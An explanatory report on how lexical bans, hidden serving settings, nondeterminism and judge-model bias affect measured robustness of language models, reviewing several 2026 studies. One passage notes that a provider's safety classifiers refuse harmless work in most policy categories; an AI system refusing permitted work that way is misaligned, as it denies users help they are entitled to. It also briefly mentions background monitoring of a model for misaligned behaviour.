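# How robust are closed commercial language models, and what can outside testing show?

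## What can an outsider see of a commercial language model?

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write an answer, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities using numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training. A model trained only to predict text is a base model, and it may continue a question with more questions. Further training on requests and answers turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind that commercial chat services run.

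An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and inspect. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) also requires the program that cuts text into tokens, a full description of the model's architecture, and enough code to compute the probability of every possible next token for any input. The provider of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own computers. Outsiders send text and read the replies on a chat website or through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests. Testing a system only by its inputs and outputs is called black-box evaluation.

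As of December 2026, the strongest closed-weight models open to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Much of the published research used older or smaller models. GPT-4o, which appears often, has three dated versions, all from 2024. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use it.

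### What robustness means

In this report, a model is robust if changing a request without changing the task has little effect on the quality of its answers. For example, someone who asks how vaccines work and wants an answer without commas still wants to know how vaccines work. If Q(x) is the average quality of a model's answers to a request x, and x′ is the altered request, then the model is robust to that change to the extent that Q(x) − Q(x′) is close to zero.

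Robustness is different from accuracy on a fixed test. A test usually puts each question in one wording. A model that gets 80% right could fall to 60% under a different wording or stay where it was, and you can't tell which from the first score. A weak model can be perfectly robust if its answers are equally poor under both wordings. Robustness is also different from resistance to deliberate attack. An attacker searches for the input that does the most damage, such as one that gets a model to explain something its developer trained it to refuse, and a single success proves the weakness. Robustness concerns how much worse the results get when people make changes for ordinary reasons. There is good reason to expect some loss, since Michaelov and colleagues cite several studies that found language models extremely sensitive to small differences in wording.

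Whether a change leaves the task the same is partly a judgement. A competent writer can avoid commas with little loss of quality, but avoiding the letter "e" would make anyone's writing much worse, so a drop in quality under that ban would be weak evidence against the model.

Testers also have to measure the quality of the answers. If a question has one right answer, a short program can check the model's response. For open-ended questions, researchers often use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers. The judge may itself be a closed-weight model, in which case the hidden settings and random variation described below also affect its scores.

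### The path of a request

A program sends its request to an endpoint, which consists of an address and a model name. The name may be an alias, which the provider may redirect, or a snapshot, which the provider offers as a fixed version. The spelling doesn't reliably show which it is. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a fixed snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page says that snapshots let users lock in a version, but lists only the undated name gpt-6-astra.

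A commercial model's name refers to a serving configuration, meaning everything that shapes an answer. Its components include the weights, system prompts, tools, filters, sampling settings, software, hardware and the machinery that routes requests (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*). An outsider can see the outputs, any data the provider attaches to them, and the public documentation. A fixed snapshot keeps only part of the configuration constant. Anthropic, for example, keeps the weights the same under each model ID but may change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and it acknowledges that such changes occasionally alter behaviour slightly. Providers have also made larger changes without announcing them.

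The table follows one request through an API. Chat websites generally offer fewer settings.

| Step | What the user can set | What the user can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the prompt | The request and a system prompt | The user's own text | Any text the provider adds |
| Filtering the request | Nothing in the filter itself | A refusal, sometimes with a reason | How the filter decides |
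| Routing | On some services, a substitute model for refused requests | On some services, the name of the model that answered | The router's rules and the hardware |
| Reasoning | On many models, how much effort to spend | The cost in tokens, sometimes a summary | The full reasoning text |
| Sampling | On some models, the temperature | The chosen tokens, on some models their log-probabilities | The full set of probabilities |
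| Filtering the answer | Nothing in the filter itself | An answer that breaks off, or a refusal | How the filter decides, sometimes the withheld text |

**The system prompt** is a block of instructions placed before the user's text. Developers who use an API write their own, while on chat websites the provider writes it. Michaelov and colleagues say that the overwhelming majority of these provider-written prompts are hidden and undocumented, and that Anthropic is among the few companies to publish any part of theirs. Models are sensitive to wording, so a result from a chat website may not hold for the API, even if both use the same model.

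Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes **filters** called classifiers, programs that sort text into categories and can block a request before the model has written anything. The refusal is returned as a successful response with an empty answer and a field that marks it as a refusal. It usually includes a policy area, such as cyber or biological harm, and Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger refusals in most of these categories.

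One of the categories could easily spoil a robustness test. It covers requests for the model to reproduce its reasoning in the answer. A common trigger is a "reasoning" field in JSON, a format of labelled fields that programs can read. Suppose a tester changes "solve this problem" to "solve this problem and return JSON with your reasoning and your answer". The classifier may block the second version. If the tester's script counts every empty answer as a bad one, it will record the block as a failure of the model.

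**Routing** can send a request to a different model from the one the tester chose. Developers can ask Anthropic's API to retry a refused request on another Claude model, and Anthropic offers a similar automatic switch in its chat app. The API response includes the name of the model that wrote the answer, and a marker shows where one model took over from another. But for about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute, and those answers carry no marker. The tester then has to check the model name and the usage record. The *Fallbacks* page from the UK government's AI Security Institute explains that, for this reason, the institute's testing software records which model served each answer.

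Anyone who looks can see that kind of switch. Ristea and Mavroudis also describe providers serving different configurations under the same name to different users or regions, for instance during a gradual rollout. An outside tester might see no sign of this.

**Reasoning** is text that many current models produce before the visible answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, API users cannot see the reasoning tokens, though they pay for them and the tokens take up room in the model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). Anthropic returns at most a summary. Users can usually set the effort, which is roughly how much reasoning the model does. Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a tester who leaves the setting blank compares them at different effort levels. Reasoning also counts towards the limit on output length. On Fable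 5.2, a low limit can end the response before any visible text appears, which a tester could mistake for a very short answer.

**Sampling** turns probabilities into text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" are both good continuations and a random number decides between them. Temperature controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives "overcast" 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, the probabilities stay the same at temperature 1 and become about 0.69 and 0.31 at 0.5. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token. Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to tokens. In natural logarithms, these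 are about −0.51 for "overcast" and −0.92 for "grey". Log-probabilities can reveal a change in the model's probabilities even when the text stays the same.

Some of the strongest models no longer support these tools. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and log-probabilities from any request in which the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier release than GPT-6.2 Astra, cannot run without reasoning, though smaller models in the family, such as GPT-6 Luna, can. Anthropic also tells developers to leave out temperature on Claude Fable 5.2, and it no longer lets them write the opening words of the model's answer. Researchers therefore cannot exactly repeat an older experiment that used temperature 0 on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

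**Filters on the answer** are the last step. Anthropic's classifiers can also stop a response midway. If the user is receiving the text as the model produces it, they are left with a fragment, which Anthropic advises developers to discard. If the user asked for the whole answer at once and had set up a substitute model, the fragment is removed and the substitute starts over, but the usage record still shows the lost tokens. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra in the background for misaligned behaviour, which triggers alerts.

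Michaelov and colleagues argue that nobody outside can reliably attribute a closed system's behaviour to the language model within it, because so many parts sit between request and answer. How much this matters depends on the question. If a ban on commas ruins an answer, the effect on the user is the same whichever component is at fault. But not knowing which component is at fault makes it much harder for a researcher to find out why it happened, or whether the next model will have the same weakness.

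### Why the same request can give different answers

Sampling is the obvious reason the same prompt can produce different outputs. Above temperature 0, the software draws tokens at random, and one different token early on changes the text the model uses to compute every later token.

Answers to the same prompt often differ even at temperature 0, where they should be identical. Anthropic warns of this in its documentation for models that accept the setting. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the differences to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and for speed its software orders the additions differently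 for batches of different sizes. The probabilities for one user's request therefore shift very slightly with the number of other people using the service at that moment. If the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, this shift can change which one the model picks.

Thinking Machines measured the effect on an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took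 42, even with an improved version of the new code. The slowdown is probably one reason services do not do this routinely.

Eighty different texts can be equally good, and both statements about Feynman's birthplace are true. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports, however, that changing the batch size or the number or version of the graphics processors can change a model's answers and affect their accuracy. It finds the largest effect in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in the first few tokens can grow into a different chain of reasoning. Users of a closed service can't see or control the batch size or the hardware.

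Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models launched since 2 August 2026, including text obtained through the API, by embedding a statistical pattern in it. A secret key and the few preceding words now supply the randomness used to choose between words such as "overcast" and "grey". Anthropic reports no effect on quality. Its explanation does not address whether two identical requests still get independent random choices, which matters to anyone who estimates a model's variability by repeating a request.

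Because of this variation, one good answer to a plain request and one poor answer to the same request without commas do not establish a weakness. The plain request may also get a poor answer sometimes, so the tester needs repeated answers to both versions.

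## What happens to open-weight models when a word or punctuation mark is banned?

A lexical constraint bans a given word or punctuation mark but leaves the answer otherwise free, as in "Do not use any commas in your response." In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added such constraints to ordinary questions. The instruction-tuned models they tested mostly obeyed the ban, but their answers became much shorter and less informative, an effect the researchers call response collapse. This differs from the "format tax", the loss of performance when a model has to answer in a format such as JSON, because the models could still answer in ordinary prose.

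### The experiment

The researchers wrote 40 questions, ten each asking for explanations, practical advice, comparisons and technical descriptions. A typical question was "Compare Python and JavaScript as programming languages". Each model answered every question without restrictions and again under each of eight bans: on commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", five linking words such as "however" and "therefore", commas together with colons, and commas together with lists. It answered each version three times, at temperature 0.7 and with a limit of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 1,080 answers per model.

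A judge model then read a free answer and a constrained answer to the same question side by side, in random order, and rated each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness and usefulness. The researchers report the loss of comprehensiveness as a percentage:

loss = (average score without the ban − average score with it) ÷ average score without the ban

For example, Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, averaged 8.89 on a ten-point scale without a ban and 6.59 with one. The score fell by 25.9%, but this does not mean that a quarter of the information disappeared.

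With GPT-4o as the judge, the average losses over the eight bans were 17.4% for Mistral-7B, 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, 34.7% for Llama-3.3-70B, 37.7% for OLMo-3-7B, 37.9% for Qwen3-30B and 48.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4o-mini, the study's only closed-weight model, lost 31.0%. A larger model did not always lose less, as the 70-billion-weight Llama lost more than the 8-billion-weight one.

The paper's headline range of 14% to 48% combines results from two judge models. The low end is GPT-4o-mini's figure for Mistral-7B, and the high end is GPT-4o's figure for Qwen-2.5-7B. For the three smaller models that both judges scored, losses were 14.2% to 39.9% when judged by GPT-4o-mini and 17.4% to 48.1% when judged by GPT-4o.

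Each judge compared 320 pairs of answers per model, one for each combination of question and ban. That is too few to say much about any single question, because answers vary a good deal at temperature 0.7, but the results across all questions are too lopsided to be chance. GPT-4o rated the answer written without the ban more comprehensive in 97.5% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B, 99.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 78.1% for Mistral-7B.

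The table gives the loss of comprehensiveness under each ban, in per cent, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Ban | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 23.5 | 31.0 | 71.0 |
| Colons | 17.0 | 28.3 | 44.3 |
| Semicolons | 12.8 | 25.6 | 41.5 |
| Lists | 2.8 | 16.8 | 18.4 |
| "The" | 20.4 | 24.2 | 50.7 |
| Linking words | 16.0 | 22.5 | 36.5 |
| Commas and colons | 35.1 | 31.7 | 71.1 |
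| Commas and lists | 10.9 | 26.6 | 51.0 |
| All eight | 17.4 | 25.9 | 48.1 |

Banning commas also cut the average answer from Llama-3.1-8B from 685 tokens to 297 and removed most of its headings, bold type and lists. Asked how vaccines work, Qwen-2.5-7B wrote 402 words in seven numbered steps. With "the" banned, it wrote a single 55-word paragraph saying that vaccines introduce weakened or dead microorganisms, immune cells produce antibodies, and the body reacts faster if a real infection comes. The shorter answer is an adequate summary, but it omits most of the explanation.

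The effect also appeared on questions that the researchers had not written. They tested three of the bans on MT-Bench, a standard set of 80 questions that includes writing, coding and mathematics, again with GPT-4o as the judge. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 40.5% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 17.2%. The paper compares these results with GPT-4o-mini's figures for the original questions. With GPT-4o as the judge and the same three bans, the losses on the original questions average about 47% for Qwen and 24% for Llama, so the effect was somewhat weaker on MT-Bench. Llama's mathematics answers, which are short even without a ban, did not get worse.

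### Why the answers get shorter

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested whether the models can write a full answer without the banned item. They let each model answer freely and then asked it to rewrite its own answer under the ban. The rewritten vaccine answer had 323 words and kept all seven steps. Across 20 combinations of question and ban, the rewritten answers kept on average 96% of the original length for Llama-3.1-8B, 91% for Mistral-7B and 59% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers conclude that the models are able to write the long answer but plan a short one when they get the question and the ban together.

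The rewriting shows that Llama and Mistral can produce long text under these bans. The result for Qwen depends on the ban. With "the" banned, rewriting raised its output from 16% to 79% of the original length, but with commas banned, rewriting raised it only from 9% to 40%, so Qwen may have real trouble writing at length without commas.

The rewriting prompt included an instruction to keep the answer comprehensive, but the paper reports no such instruction for the answers written in one step. Some of the recovery may therefore come from that instruction, and adding it to the one-step prompt would have been an easy way to test this. The recovery figures also measure length, not quality. In the vaccine example, Qwen often deleted the articles without rewording the sentence, which left phrases like "when vaccine enters a body".

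Another possibility is that long prose without commas is so unusual that the model avoids it. The researchers tested this by using the base version of each model to measure perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token and is lower for more predictable text. For Llama, free answers had a perplexity of 1.8 and full-length rewritten ones 2.0, so the constrained text was only slightly less predictable. For Qwen, perplexity rose from 2.0 to 5.1, which again suggests some real difficulty. The researchers add that the collapsed answers were no more predictable than the rewritten ones, so the models were not simply drifting towards the likeliest text. Their measurements support this for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral's collapsed answers were more predictable, with a perplexity of 2.2 compared with 2.8 for the rewritten ones.

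#### The missing word or the instruction?

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think that instruction tuning teaches a model a small set of templates for good answers, and that a ban blocks tokens these templates need. If so, banning both commas and lists should make answers worse than banning commas alone, because it leaves a model fewer options. But in the table above, all three models gave better answers under the combined ban, and Qwen's loss fell from 71.0% to 51.0%. This is probably because the list ban ends with the instruction to "write only in flowing prose paragraphs", which specifies what to do as well as what to avoid.

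The semicolon result also suggests that the instruction itself causes the loss. A full stop can nearly always replace a semicolon, yet Llama-3.1-8B still lost 25.6% under this ban. None of the eight bans covered a word that was never going to appear, such as "zebra" in an answer about vaccines. Such a ban would have been a useful control, because if it also shortened the answers, the missing word could not be the cause.

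More direct evidence comes from the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models play it in Italian with 194 cards. In one condition, the prompt listed the forbidden words. In another, software blocked those words as the model wrote. A judge model then tried to guess the target word. With Gemma-3-4B both giving the clues and guessing, the target was among the ten most likely guesses for 17.0% of cards when software blocked the words and 11.3% when the prompt banned them. With gpt-oss-20b guessing, the figures were 8.8% and 3.6%. These differences amount to only ten or eleven cards, but they fit Candussio and colleagues' explanation that a model told to avoid words becomes too cautious and says too little.

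#### Predicting the length before the answer begins

If a short answer is determined in advance, there should be some trace of this in the model's internal state before it writes anything. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used linear probes, which predict the length of the coming answer from a weighted sum of those numbers. Only someone with the model's weights can do this. The researchers took the numbers at the last token of 120 prompts, made up of 40 questions in their plain form, with commas banned, and with "the" banned.

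They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the squared differences from the average length. A perfect prediction scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. The best probes reached 0.51 for Mistral-7B, 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.85 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.94 for Qwen3-30B and 0.93 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Models with larger losses generally had more predictable lengths (correlation 0.92). In the base versions of Llama and Qwen-2.5, R² was negative at every layer.

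These results show that the internal state contains information about the coming length, but not that the model uses it to decide the length. Bans could explain much of the pattern, because two thirds of the prompts contained one and bans shorten answers. A probe that detected only the ban would therefore predict length quite well. Suppose free answers average 400 words and constrained ones 100, with a standard deviation of 50 words within each group. Guessing the group average then gives an R² of 0.89. If the ban shortened answers by only 50 words, the same guess would give 0.18. So R² would rise with the severity of the collapse in length, even if the probe had found no plan.

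The extra sentence makes constrained prompts trivial to identify, which is why the researchers say they predicted length instead. But the extra sentence also helps predict length. Qwen-2.5-7B already reached 0.77 at the first layer they probed, where the model has done very little processing. A fairer test would predict differences in length among prompts with the same ban. Establishing a cause would require changing the internal state and seeing whether the answer gets longer, which the paper leaves to future work.

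The researchers also compared next-token probabilities with and without a ban, and found large differences within the first three tokens. For example, Llama began an answer about gradient descent with a bold heading when nothing was banned, but with a plain sentence under a ban. This is consistent with the model committing early to a different kind of answer. The differences were even larger later on, but those mean less because by then the model was continuing different text.

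#### Does instruction tuning create the weakness?

The paper's strongest claim is that instruction tuning causes the collapse. Its evidence is that base models showed no consistent loss under the same bans. With GPT-4o as the judge, base Llama lost 8%, base Mistral lost 11% and base Qwen gained 7%. The judge rated the answer written without a ban more comprehensive in 55% of pairs for Llama, 59% for Mistral and 45% for Qwen, all fairly close to half.

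On average, base Qwen gained 7%, while tuned Qwen lost 48.1%. The gap was much smaller for Mistral, whose base model lost 11% and tuned model lost 17.4%. But banning "the" hurt the base versions of Llama and Mistral about as much as the tuned ones. Base Llama lost 23% and tuned Llama 24.2%, while base Mistral lost 24% and tuned Mistral 20.4%.

Base models also started with scores of about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 to 9 for the tuned models, so their scores had less room to fall. And without training in following instructions, they may have ignored many of the bans, which would have left their answers unchanged. The paper reports that the tuned versions of Llama and Qwen complied 94% and 96% of the time on average, but it gives no such figures for base models. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that tuned models respond to a ban in a consistent way, usually by writing less,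 and base models do not.

Tuning does not seem to make models worse in general at writing around a missing word. In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) left the prompt unchanged and used software to block the model's first choice of token whenever it was about to start a new word. They tested this on school mathematics problems that the model had solved without the block. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B still solved 48% of them, against 8% for the base version. For Gemma-3-12B the figures were 90% and 25%. Only Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no difference, at 16% and 14%. Larger models generally solved more, and the tuned 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 solved 93%.

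This does not refute Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, because solving a sum is a different task from explaining vaccines, but it makes the missing word less likely to be the cause of the collapse. Tuned models mostly handle missing words better than base models when software blocks the words, and the collapse appears when the prompt includes an instruction not to use a word.

### Do the scores measure a real loss?

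All of these results rely on the judge models' scores. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which comes from a different company than the two GPT judges. The loss was 18.2% for Mistral-7B and 28.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, slightly more than with GPT-4o, and the models ranked in the same order. A quirk of OpenAI's models therefore doesn't explain the losses. All three judges could still share a bias, most obviously a preference for long answers.

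Judge models' preference for longer text is well documented. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four judge models, including GPT-4o-mini, to choose between summaries of newspaper articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although the average difference between winner and loser was only 13 or 14 words. When the researchers forced all the summaries to about the same length, the longer one won 57%. Longer summaries may sometimes deserve to win, so the 74% may not all be bias. The length gap was much larger in the comma experiment, where the free answer was often hundreds of words longer.

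#### Human raters

Ten people with graduate-level education in science or engineering also compared the answers, 320 pairs for each of three models. They did not know that there was a ban or which answer was constrained. The table shows how far their ratings fell, in per cent.

| Criterion | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of key ideas | 14.3 | 22.5 | 41.4 |
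| Comprehensiveness | 17.4 | 27.0 | 46.9 |
| Helpfulness | 17.1 | 27.4 | 43.7 |
| Correctness | 6.0 | 11.2 | 21.8 |
| Readability | 8.5 | 15.1 | 31.5 |
| Conciseness | 5.5 | 14.7 | 27.3 |

On comprehensiveness, the human figures are within about a percentage point of GPT-4o's for all three models. This is the paper's best evidence that people also notice what the judges detected.

The researchers argue that the ban removed content more than polish, because scores on the information criteria fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as scores on readability and conciseness. Their averages leave out correctness, although they list it as an information criterion. Including it lowers the ratios to about 1.3 to 2.0, so the pattern is weaker but still holds.

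It is also odd that the raters found much shorter answers less concise. Under the scoring guide, a short answer with little in it counts as empty rather than concise, which may explain this. Or a poor overall impression may have lowered every score. The raters didn't know about the ban, so they would also have read an answer without "the" as clumsy English.

#### Counting facts

The researchers tried to address the length problem by counting claims. For eight of the questions, GPT-4o broke each free answer into 11 to 20 separate claims and checked which ones the constrained answer also conveyed, allowing for different wording. Across 192 pairs, the constrained answers kept 49.8% of the claims and 49.0% of the length. The researchers argue that if the bans had removed only padding, the answers should have kept a larger share of their claims than of their length.

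Two unrestricted answers to the same question would not contain all the same claims either, and the study does not measure how much they would share. Its results suggest that the overlap could be low. When lists were banned, Mistral's answers were slightly longer than its unrestricted ones (105.5% of the length) but contained only 59.2% of their claims. The researchers take this as a sign that answers can lose content without getting shorter, but it could equally be ordinary variation in which facts an answer mentions.

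If two full-length answers normally share about 60% of their claims, Llama lost little content. Its comma-free answers were half as long as its free ones but still conveyed 55.0% of the claims. Qwen's comma-free answers conveyed only 33.9%, which is hard to explain by variation alone. The 49.8% is therefore reasonable evidence of lost content for Qwen and weak evidence for the other two. Running the same check on pairs of free answers would settle how much overlap is normal.

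#### Scoring answers one at a time

Most automatic evaluations show the judge one answer at a time. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the average measured loss was 3.5%. It was 23.4% when the same judge saw the answers side by side. Under the ban on lists, the measured loss was zero with single scoring and 12.9% with side-by-side scoring.

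They suggest that a short answer can look fine on its own. Each sentence is accurate and clear, so the judge gives it about 8 out of 10. When a fuller answer is next to it, the judge can detect what is missing. This explanation is plausible, and it matters for testing constrained systems because a small or zero loss under single scoring doesn't show that the answers are as good as before.

But the two methods also measured different things. The single-answer score averaged four ratings, including one for clarity, which need not fall when an answer gets shorter. The single-answer prompt instructed the judge to ignore formatting, while the side-by-side prompt counted "structured explanation" as part of comprehensiveness and instructed the judge to be discriminating and use the full scale. Some of the gap between 3.5% and 23.4% must come from these differences.

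Side-by-side scoring makes small differences between answers count for more, whether or not they matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers for which they knew the judge's preference and rewrote the less preferred answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges, four open-weight models, changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared answers side by side, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately. In a separate test with answers of equal quality, single scores were identical at least 84% of the time, while judges that saw both answers almost always picked a winner. So the larger loss that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found with side-by-side scoring is not necessarily the true one.

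#### Tasks with a right answer

Questions with one right answer avoid the problem because length earns no credit. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems a model had solved and turned features of its correct solutions into requirements, such as length, style or the use of a particular word. They then gave the model each problem again with five of these requirements added. The model's first solution already met all five, so the requirements did not rule out a correct answer. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 65.4% of the problems the second time and Llama-3.1-8B 70.8%, averaged over mathematics, programming and questions that combine several facts.

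The requirements explain only part of that loss. When Qi and colleagues made the wording of the mathematics problems longer without adding any requirement, both models solved about 93%, compared with about 87% with the requirements. So roughly half of the loss in mathematics came from changing the wording. The rest still suggests that an instruction can lower accuracy even when it takes nothing away.

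Banning words does not always make answers worse. In *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, Jehu-Appiah (2026) told six closed-weight models to avoid 20 filler words, such as "very" and "just", while answering reasoning questions. Accuracy rose from 83.0% to 89.7% among answers that obeyed the ban. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, falling from 84.0% to 82.7%. A model can probably leave a few paragraphs out of its answer to a logic question and still get it right, but leaving them out of an open-ended explanation removes content the reader wanted.

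### Is a shorter answer worse?

No prompt in the main experiment included a request for a comprehensive answer. One of the 40 questions is "Explain gradient descent in simple terms", and a page of headings and bullet points may be too much for that. A person who forbids commas might also want simple, brief writing, and a model trained on human preferences could have learned that association. If so, the judges gave the model lower scores for interpreting the request correctly.

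The usefulness ratings do not settle the matter. They fell almost exactly as the comprehensiveness ratings did, with a correlation of at least 0.94 for every combination of model and judge, which suggests that the judges hardly distinguished between the two. The human raters found the constrained answers less helpful, but they were judging helpfulness to someone who had asked the question without the constraint.

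Still, the objection probably doesn't explain everything. A ban on "the" or on semicolons doesn't suggest that the user wants less information, and someone who wanted a short answer could ask for one. The size of the cut also matters. Llama's comma-free answers, at about 300 tokens, could satisfy many readers. On the eight questions used for counting facts, Qwen's comma-free answers were about a tenth of the original length, and few people who ask how something works would expect so large a cut. A better experiment would state the desired length in both versions of the request, or have the people who wrote the requests judge the answers.

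### Instructions that people really give

Few people ask for an explanation without commas, and the researchers describe their bans as stress tests. They also tested four instructions that a business might put in a system prompt, using the same 40 questions and having GPT-4o compare the answers side by side.

| Instruction | Loss for Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Loss for Qwen-2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a professional tone | 12.6 | 20.2 |
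| No preamble | 17.6 | 40.4 |
| Hedge all claims | 26.4 | 26.8 |
| Use plain language | 33.1 | 50.1 |
| All four | 22.5 | 34.4 |

The most surprising result came from the "no preamble" instruction, which tells the model to leave out openers such as "Certainly!" or "Great question!" and start with the substance. Qwen's average answer fell from 448 words to 113. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that the friendly opener triggers the long, structured answer, so the model doesn't begin one without it.

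The paper's examples do not fit this explanation well. Qwen's unrestricted answer about vaccines begins "Vaccines work by", and Llama's answer about gradient descent begins with a heading, so neither had a conversational opener to remove. A simpler explanation is that the instruction sounds like a request to get to the point. People who don't want pleasantries often want brevity too, so the objection about the user's wishes is strongest here. Even so, a developer who only wanted to remove "Certainly!" would probably not expect to lose three quarters of the text.

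Two of the other instructions, to use plain language and to hedge, affect the score directly. The researchers acknowledge that plain language is bound to lose some technical detail. Hedging makes an answer sound less assertive, and Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive tone sways judges in side-by-side comparisons. Part of the loss of 26% or 27% may therefore be a reaction to tone.

### How far the results reach

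All six open-weight models date from 2024 and 2025, and most of the detailed work, including the rewriting test and the human ratings, used models with only 7 or 8 billion weights. The six models also answer directly, while many current models reason first. Reasoning might let a model plan a full answer within the ban, but the evidence is limited. In the Taboo experiment, reasoning raised the share of gpt-oss-20b's descriptions that followed the rules from 72.2% to 97.4%, but Candussio and colleagues found no consistent improvement in how easily the target word could be guessed from them.

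Answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens. Llama's unconstrained answers averaged 685 tokens, so some probably hit the limit and were cut off. If so, the constraint shortened answers by more than the measurements show, and the judge compared some unfinished unconstrained answers with complete constrained ones. Because of the limit, the experiment also can't show what happens to answers of several thousand tokens.

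## Do closed-weight models show the same weaknesses?

Two papers from April 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested bans on words and punctuation. The bans worsened the answers of the one closed-weight model they included, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, about as much as those of the open-weight models. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) studied required formats such as JSON. Averaged across the formats, all six open-weight models became less accurate, but three of the four closed-weight models lost no accuracy.

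### GPT-4o-mini under the bans

GPT-4o-mini answered the same 40 questions under the same eight bans as the open-weight models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The bans lowered its average comprehensiveness score from 8.97 to 6.19 and its average answer length from 472 words to 216. The 31.0% drop in score was close to the 33.6% average for the six open-weight models. In paired comparisons, GPT-4o rated the answer written without a ban more comprehensive 99.1% of the time.

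The table compares its loss under each ban, in per cent, with the average for Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Ban | GPT-4o-mini | Three open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Commas | 42.1 | 41.8 |
| Colons | 30.4 | 29.9 |
| Semicolons | 32.6 | 26.6 |
| Lists | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| "The" | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| Linking words | 27.2 | 25.0 |
| Commas and colons | 41.2 | 46.0 |
| Commas and lists | 26.7 | 29.5 |
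| All eight | 31.0 | 30.5 |

The three open-weight models differ a lot from each other, so it is partly luck that their average is this close to GPT-4o-mini's result. But the bans also rank in a similar order. In both cases, comma bans do the most damage and list bans the least, and banning both commas and lists does less damage than banning commas alone.

This is weak evidence of a common cause. The researchers studied the cause in open-weight models by reading their internal states and by having models rewrite their own free answers under the ban. Only OpenAI can read GPT-4o-mini's internal states. Anyone with API access could run the rewriting test on it, but the researchers ran that test on only three open-weight models. The human ratings and the check with a Claude judge covered the same three, so the figure for GPT-4o-mini depends on a single judge from the same company and model family.

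### The format tax

Lee and colleagues define the format tax as performance in free text minus performance in a required format. They used JSON, XML (which puts each part of the answer between labelled tags), Markdown (which marks headings with symbols) and LaTeX (a typesetting language). On the questions with right answers, each format had separate places for the reasoning and the answer. The prompt described the format with a formal grammar, two examples, or both.

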